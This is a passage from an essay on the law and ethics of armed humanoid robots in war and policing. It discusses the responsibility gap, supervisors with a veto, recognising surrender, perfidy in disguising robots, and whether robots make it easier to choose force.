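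If nobody was supervising the robot, the charge would rest entirely on decisions people made before it entered the house. A commander who knew the robot couldn't distinguish residents from fighters would be at serious risk of conviction, because the law forbids indiscriminate attacks. The hardest case is a robot that passed demanding tests, went through every review and then failed in a way nobody had reason to expect, because there might be no one to convict. To that extent the responsibility gap is real, although the same can happen when a thoroughly tested missile goes astray.

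Investigators would also have to rule out enemy interference. The Independent (Uganda) suggests that an enemy could take over robots through hidden software flaws and use them to commit "untraceable atrocities". If that happened in the plumber's kitchen, the enemy would be mainly responsible for the killing. An army could also falsely claim such an attack to protect its own officers, so a reliable record of who sent each command would matter to both sides.

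### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest operator can take the blame, though that person may have had little control over what happened. The operator then protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the level of cooling water in the steam generator tank, and misleading readings made the operators think there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. But managers had kept the plant running for weeks despite trouble with a clogged pipe, and had told workers to test valves in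 a way that saved time and money. Elish objects to telling only the operators' part of the story, though she does not deny that they made the accident worse.

She also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver's job, much like that of a supervisor with a veto, was to watch a machine that usually drove by itself and step in during an emergency.

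Sparrow worries that nobody will take the blame, while Elish worries that the wrong person will. Both could be right in the plumber's case. The supervisor is easy to blame because he was on duty with a stop button and didn't press it, and an army that quickly punished him might never ask who had decided that ten seconds was enough.

Some supervisors will deserve the blame, such as one who was watching a film. Investigators could test whether a supervisor was at fault by showing the recording, with the same countdown and distractions, to 20 other trained supervisors who don't know what happened. If 15 of them also let the robot shoot, the arrangement was probably at fault. If 19 stopped it, the original supervisor's failure to do so would be much harder to excuse.

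### A company employee at the controls

During a trial, the remote operator could easily be an employee of the robot's manufacturer, because the company's engineers may be the only people who know how to drive a prototype. It is unclear who operated the two Phantoms in Ukraine.

A civilian employee who fires a weapon in a war takes a direct part in the fighting, so the enemy may lawfully attack him while he does so. A captured soldier can't be tried merely for fighting within the law of war, but a civilian generally can. The enemy could therefore prosecute the employee for murder even if he had shot an armed fighter. Ukraine, or any other country that wanted him to operate a weapon, could avoid this risk of prosecution by enlisting him first.

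The same rules on war crimes would apply to an employee as to a soldier, but it might be less clear which court could try him. Ukraine could prosecute a killing on its own territory. American courts can try contractors for serious crimes committed while supporting US forces abroad, but that power might not cover an employee working under a private agreement with Ukraine's army. The American law on war crimes covers US citizens anywhere, though carelessness alone would not be enough to convict him.

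Even a strong case can end badly for the victims. In 2007, guards from the American security company Blackwater shot dead civilians in Baghdad's Nisour Square, 14 by US prosecutors' count. The guards' lawyers argued that the law on military contractors did not cover them because they worked for the State Department rather than the armed forces. A jury convicted four of the guards in 2014, and President Trump pardoned them in 2020.

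The company would have supplied the employee who fired as well as the robot, so the plumber's family could accuse it of training or supervising the employee badly. The company might claim the protections that American courts have given to military contractors. A state, whether Ukraine or the United States, would still be responsible if the employee was acting on its instructions or under its control, even though a company employed him.

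The most practical problem is evidence, because the company would employ the main suspect, hold the robot's log and have a financial interest in the outcome. An army that allowed this arrangement should insist on its own copy of the log, sent automatically during the mission, and give one of its officers the power to stop the robot.

### Whether a veto removes responsibility

Responsibility remains when a person moves from in the loop to on the loop, but much of it shifts from the operator to the people who chose how long the veto window lasts, how many robots each supervisor oversees and where the robots could fire. Some also falls on the officials who bought a robot that attacks when its supervisor does not respond. DiNapoli complains that talk of the loop draws attention away from these people, who make their decisions long before the attack.

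Punishing them would be much harder than punishing the operator. A prosecutor would have to prove what each official knew about a risk months or years before the plumber died. The engineer could point to the army's specification, the buyer to the test results and the commander to the officials who had approved the robot. Each might be partly right, and a criminal court could acquit all of them. A veto can therefore leave fewer people facing punishment, even though just as many contributed to the death.

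A narrower form of the promise that Champagne and Tonkens propose would help. Before each mission, one named officer could read the robots' measured error rates, then sign for how many robots are used, where they may fire and how long supervisors have to veto an attack. He would be responsible for those choices, but not for everything the robots did. If he allowed ten seconds for a veto after an exercise had shown that supervisors needed twenty, prosecutors would have a signed and dated record of his decision.

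## What the human shape changes

Most of the problems with armed humanoids also arise with other armed robots. A machine gun on tracks also has to stop firing at a man who surrenders, and it keeps its owner's soldiers out of danger just as a humanoid would. The human shape matters most when a robot gets close enough to take prisoners and when people mistake it for a person. The shape may also change how much people trust the robot and blame it for mistakes, though the experiments on this did not involve armed humanoids.

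### Recognising surrender

Article 41 of Additional Protocol I forbids attacks on anyone who is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. This includes a soldier who is in enemy hands, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or cannot defend himself because of wounds or sickness. He loses this protection if he commits a hostile act or tries to escape. According to *The Rule of Surrender in International Humanitarian Law* (Buchan, 2018), the rule is also customary law, so it binds states that never joined the protocol, such as the United States.

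To decide whether a surrender counts, Buchan asks whether the soldier did something that clearly showed he had stopped fighting, whether the other side could reasonably have noticed, and whether he submitted to his captors without conditions. Many military manuals accept laying down a weapon and raising both hands as surrender. They disagree about the white flag, which in the American view signals only a wish to negotiate. A soldier taken by surprise can also surrender by raising his arms while he still has his rifle, so a robot that attacked everyone its software labelled as armed might shoot him unlawfully.

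*Twenty Seconds to Comply* (Sparrow, 2015) explains why recognizing surrender is hard for software. Detecting a person with a gun is easier than working out what that person is doing and intends, and the signs of surrender vary between armies and situations. Software has since become much better at tracking body positions, but *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) still identifies unreliable recognition of lawful targets as critics' core objection to autonomous weapons.

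Indoors, a humanoid would have very little time to judge whether someone is a threat. At its walking speed of 1.7 metres per second, the Phantom would cross a four-metre room in under two and a half seconds. A man on the far side might move his rifle to put it down, which could briefly look like taking aim. A wounded man might give no signal that he is surrendering.

If the robot fires after a ten-second countdown, the man it is targeting may raise his hands partway through. The robot's software would have to keep checking for surrender and cancel the countdown by itself, because the supervisor may still be studying the first picture. For the same reason, an operator's approval to fire should lapse if the man surrenders before the robot fires.

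Article 41 also protects a person who "should be recognized" as out of the fight. This is better read as protecting anyone whom a careful soldier in the same doorway would have recognized as such, even if the robot's camera was too poor to show the person's raised hands. Otherwise, an army could reduce its duties by buying worse cameras.

### Taking prisoners

Soldiers have already surrendered to armed robots that look nothing like people. *Russian Soldiers Seen Surrendering to Gun-Wielding Robot* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a video from January 2026 that appears to show three Russians leaving a building with their arms raised in front of a Ukrainian ground robot with a machine gun. Oleg Fedorishin of DevDroid, which makes the robot, says this was not the only such case. According to Antena 3's *Niciun risc pentru trupele noastre*, the surrenders surprised him, and he suspects that Ukrainian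 soldiers were nearby. DroneXL (2026) reports another case near Kharkiv, where Russians surrendered to explosive drones and a ground robot carrying a bomb.

Ukraine also claims to have captured more than 250 Russians in an operation that dropped robots with heavy guns more than 10 kilometres behind Russian lines. CNN could not verify this (Kottasová and Vlasova, 2026, *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation*). Operators controlled the robots remotely, so a person could judge whether the Russians were surrendering.

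Lawyers have long disagreed about whether troops on the ground can surrender to an aircraft, whose crew cannot take them into custody. During the Iraq war, American helicopter pilots killed two insurgents who were trying to surrender, after receiving legal advice that people cannot surrender to an aircraft. *The Legal and Practical Challenges of Surrendering to Drones* (Articles of War, 2023), by two US military lawyers, rejects that strict view. It discusses a Ukrainian programme in which a Russian soldier raises his hands, the operator moves a drone up and down to acknowledge him, and the soldier follows it to Ukrainian troops. It compares the operator to a lone infantryman escorting prisoners, and suggests that the drone does not need to be armed.

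Their comparison works because the operator can see the prisoner and direct him. A robot that has lost its link to the operator may face a man with his hands up when nobody can accept his surrender. It should still hold its fire, but it may be unable to keep him there. Sparrow warns that if people often surrender to machines and rejoin the fighting once the machines leave, armies may start treating every such surrender as a trick.

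Hands could give a humanoid an advantage in taking prisoners. It might take a prisoner's rifle, tie his wrists or bandage his leg, which an armed robot on tracks can't do. But robots still fail at opening doors, and restraining a frightened adult without hurting him is much harder. For now, a humanoid would probably have to lead prisoners to soldiers, as a drone does.

### Less excuse to fire first

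A soldier who approaches a surrendering enemy risks a hidden grenade. Fedorishin points out that if a robot approaches instead, the worst outcome is the loss of the robot. *Disruptive Technology and the Future of International Law* similarly argues that capturing an enemy instead of killing him becomes realistic once a robot bears the danger. A robot entering a house could call out, wait for an answer and hold its fire even if the people inside shot at it.

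Buchan explains that the law of war doesn't generally require an army to offer enemy fighters a chance to surrender before attacking them, however badly outmatched they are. But people who parachute from an aircraft in distress must get a reasonable opportunity to surrender when they land in enemy territory.

A robot's expendability matters when it shoots someone who was already surrendering. Sparrow sets out three possible standards for how well a robot must recognise surrender: as well as soldiers actually do, as well as soldiers who make every reasonable effort, or almost perfectly. Armies should accept at least the second, because someone who surrenders to a robot deserves no less protection than someone who surrenders to a soldier. What counts as reasonable effort depends on the danger to the shooter. A soldier with half a second to decide may shoot by mistake because he fears for his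 life, but an army can't offer that excuse for a robot alone in a corridor.

The excuse applies again if soldiers are standing behind the robot, since a bullet aimed at it could hit them. Commanders may also be less willing to risk a Phantom than one of Ukraine's much cheaper ground robots.

### Uniforms, civilian clothes and body heat

Article 37 of Additional Protocol I forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. An army commits perfidy when it deliberately makes the enemy believe that the law of war protects someone, then betrays that belief. Standard examples are pretending to surrender, to be wounded or to be a civilian. Ruses such as camouflage, decoys and false radio messages are lawful because they mislead the enemy without abusing legal protection. With a robot, the people who disguised or programmed it would commit the perfidy.

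An army may dress a humanoid as one of its own soldiers, as Norinco did when it gave its robot a helmet and camouflage. The disguise doesn't abuse any legal protection, because an enemy who mistakes the robot for a soldier still believes he may shoot it. But Article 39 of the protocol forbids dressing it in the enemy's uniform for an attack, even when doing so isn't perfidy.

Civilian clothes are the most dangerous disguise. A humanoid in a long coat could walk towards a checkpoint at dusk and shoot guards who hold their fire because they think it is a civilian. This would be perfidy under Article 37. If the robot only watched the checkpoint and walked away, Article 37 wouldn't apply, because the robot would not have killed, injured or captured anyone. A human scout caught in civilian clothes could face trial as a spy, whereas a captured robot costs its owner only money. An army might therefore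 be tempted to send robot scouts dressed as civilians, and guards who learned of this might start shooting at real civilians.

Falls create a similar problem without any disguise. A humanoid lying motionless in a uniform could look like a wounded soldier, and an enemy medic might go to help it. Programming it to lie still and then shoot whoever came close would be perfidy. If it had simply fallen and later got up to continue its task, there would be no intent to deceive, but the enemy might still stop trusting that bodies on the ground were harmless, and wounded soldiers would suffer as a result.

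*March of the Machines*, a TIME article reprinted by The Independent (Uganda), suggests that the Phantom could confuse enemy surveillance because its heat signature resembles a person's. The reporter makes this claim in his own words and gives no measurement. It is plausible at a distance, where a robot and a person might both appear on a thermal camera as warm, upright shapes. Up close, a robot's motors would probably make its joints hottest, while a clothed person usually shows most heat at the face and hands. Using the robot as a decoy would be a lawful ruse, but a heated dummy would be far cheaper.

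The resemblance would also make defence against humanoids more dangerous. The Red Cross proposal would let an autonomous weapon attack armed robots but not people. Sparrow points out that restricting weapons to uncrewed targets works only if the weapons can tell them from crewed ones, and that a robotic tank may look very much like an ordinary tank. Humanoids look like people, so a weapon that identified them by shape and heat might kill a soldier or a resident instead.

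### Blame, trust and attachment

People sometimes blame a humanoid for harm even when a person is controlling it. In *Do People Hold a Humanoid Robot Morally Accountable for the Harm It Causes?* (2012), the psychologist Peter Kahn and colleagues had 40 students play a game with a humanoid that a researcher was operating out of sight. The robot then wrongly denied them a $20 prize. In interviews afterwards, 65% held the robot at least partly accountable. They blamed it less than they would have blamed a person, but more than they would a vending machine.

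That experiment had no machine-looking robot for comparison. *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2016) tested appearance directly with a story in which four people will die unless someone sacrifices one other person. Participants blamed a human more for making the sacrifice than for doing nothing. They blamed a robot more for doing nothing, but only when the picture showed a mechanical-looking one. When it showed a humanoid, the difference between human and robot disappeared. The robot's shape therefore affected which choice people blamed more, but this does not show that they blame humanoids more in general.

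Of these experiments, *Whose Job Is It Anyway?* (Hinds, Roberts and Jones, 2004) has the clearest lesson for a supervisor. Its 292 participants worked on a sorting and assembly task with a person, a humanlike robot or a machinelike robot. They took more responsibility for the result with the machinelike robot than with the humanlike one, especially when the robot ranked below them. Hinds and colleagues recommend machinelike robots where people need to feel personally responsible, as a supervisor with a stop button does.

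How a human shape affects trust is less clear. Human likeness made only a modest difference in Holbrook's drone experiment. *A Meta-Analysis on the Effectiveness of Anthropomorphism in Human-Robot Interaction* (Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch, 2021) combined 78 studies with about 6,000 participants, though most of the robots had nothing to do with weapons. Humanlike features had a medium-sized positive effect overall on how people perceived and responded to robots, but no effect on perceived safety, empathy or task performance.

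Soldiers can also grow attached to robots that aren't humanlike. For her 2013 doctoral research, Julie Carpenter interviewed 23 American bomb-disposal specialists, who worked with small tracked robots. They described anger and sadness when a robot was destroyed, but said their feelings did not affect their work. In 2007, the Washington Post reported that an army colonel had stopped a test of an insect-shaped mine-clearing robot because he found it inhumane to watch the robot drag itself along on its last leg. Neither case shows whether a human face would strengthen these feelings.

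A remote supervisor would usually see the street through the robot's cameras and not see the robot itself, so its appearance would probably affect him less than it affected people who worked beside a robot in a laboratory. Soldiers who enter a house with the robot are more exposed to this effect. They might assume that a machine with a head and eyes has noticed what they have noticed, or hesitate to shut it down because they would have to watch it collapse. An army could reduce these risks by giving the robot a plain sensor block instead of a face, and by including both the remote supervisor and the soldiers beside the robot when it tests who stops a wrongful attack.

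A robot's human shape may also affect who gets blamed after a killing. If people readily blame a humanoid, a company or army could more easily say that "the robot" made a mistake, even though only people can answer for the killing in court. Investigators should state in their first report who was controlling the robot and what that person could see.

### The argument for sending robots

*March of the Machines* (Campbell, 2026) opens with LeBlanc's claim of a "moral imperative", which is about who should face the danger. He told CBN that an armed humanoid frightens people until they consider that the alternative is someone's son or daughter. His nine-year-old son wants to become a Marine, and LeBlanc says he has nine years to build robots so that the job no longer exists for him.

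According to The Independent (Uganda), he also thinks that huge armies of humanoids would cancel out each side's advantage and discourage escalation, much as nuclear weapons do. If they did fight, he expects "droid battles" to be an economic contest, which he prefers to one that kills people. Collin Otis, a co-founder of the weapons-software company Scout AI, similarly expects machines to fight machines until one side clearly wins and the other surrenders, because no country would want to send its people against the machines.

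If a government has good reason to enter a defended building and would otherwise send soldiers, the moral argument for sending a robot is strong, because it is better to lose a machine than a 19-year-old. But if the government would have stayed out of the fight for fear of losing soldiers, the robot makes an additional attack possible instead of saving a soldier.

The nuclear comparison is much weaker. Nuclear weapons deter because a country that uses them could bring about millions of deaths on its own side, whereas losing robots would cost it money. As robots become cheaper and easier to replace, they protect soldiers better but the prospect of losing them deters less, so LeBlanc can't easily claim both benefits.

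Ukraine offers an early test of the idea that robot armies cancel each other out. Russian drones defeated the assault by 28 armed ground robots in November 2026, but neither side stopped fighting. Axe thought the defeat would matter little because Ukraine was building ground robots by the tens of thousands and the next 28 might get through. The robots have also fought people, and Russian soldiers have surrendered to them. A country that lost its robots might surrender, as Otis expects, but one defending its own territory could keep fighting with soldiers.

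### Whether robots make force easier to choose

Jennifer Kavanagh of Defense Priorities makes the main objection to LeBlanc. "The human cost of war sometimes keeps us out of war," she told TIME. The article's example is a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. Sending an American warship through it would be a grave step. Sending an uncrewed submarine would seem less confrontational, and so would sinking it. Each side might then take a risk it would otherwise avoid, and the exchange could grow into a war.

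Recent history supports both sides. NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 without losing anyone in combat, and its governments would have found a ground invasion much harder to approve. But losing an uncrewed machine can also give leaders a reason not to retaliate. In June 2019, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike at the last moment. He said that killing an estimated 150 people would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He would have been under much more pressure to retaliate if the aircraft had carried a crew.

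Robots therefore seem likely to make it easier to start using force and, in some cases, easier not to retaliate. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether the fighting stays between machines. Both governments can back down more easily after an empty submarine is sunk than after a robot shoots a family at home.

Aircraft and missiles already let governments attack without risking many soldiers. But they can't search houses, run checkpoints or guard a town after the bombing, and the need to send troops for this work discourages some wars. Humanoids designed to work in buildings could in principle do it. If they ever did it well enough, their shape would let them replace troops and so weaken a restraint on war that drones have left mostly in place. Today's robots are far from able to occupy a town.

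### Border patrol and policing

The same concern applies within a country, and it is more than theoretical because LeBlanc has described talks about using robots to patrol the southern US border. No contract has been reported, and a patrol robot would not have to carry a weapon. It could look for people in the desert, give them water and call an officer.

An armed robot would face stricter rules at the border than in battle, because the law of war would not normally apply. In *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), the US Supreme Court ruled that police may not shoot a fleeing suspect unless they have good reason to believe he poses a serious threat to an officer or others. Border agents have shot people who threw rocks at them, but a rock thrown at a robot threatens property, not an officer's life, so when the robot is alone there would rarely be a lawful reason for it to shoot.

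A police robot can kill without having a human shape. In 2016, police in Dallas used a remote-controlled bomb-disposal robot to deliver an explosive that killed a gunman who had murdered five officers. Officers had a strong reason to keep their distance from him. The danger is that police who own armed robots might use them for less urgent work, since the risk to officers would no longer discourage a raid.

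Robots could also remove a check on governments that want to use force against their own people. In August 1991, Soviet commandos refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the attempted coup soon collapsed. A government with teleoperated robots would still need operators, any of whom could refuse. If each operator supervised six robots that fired unless he objected, the government would need fewer willing people. An operator who walked away would not stop the robots from firing. Requiring a person to approve every shot would preserve some of that check.
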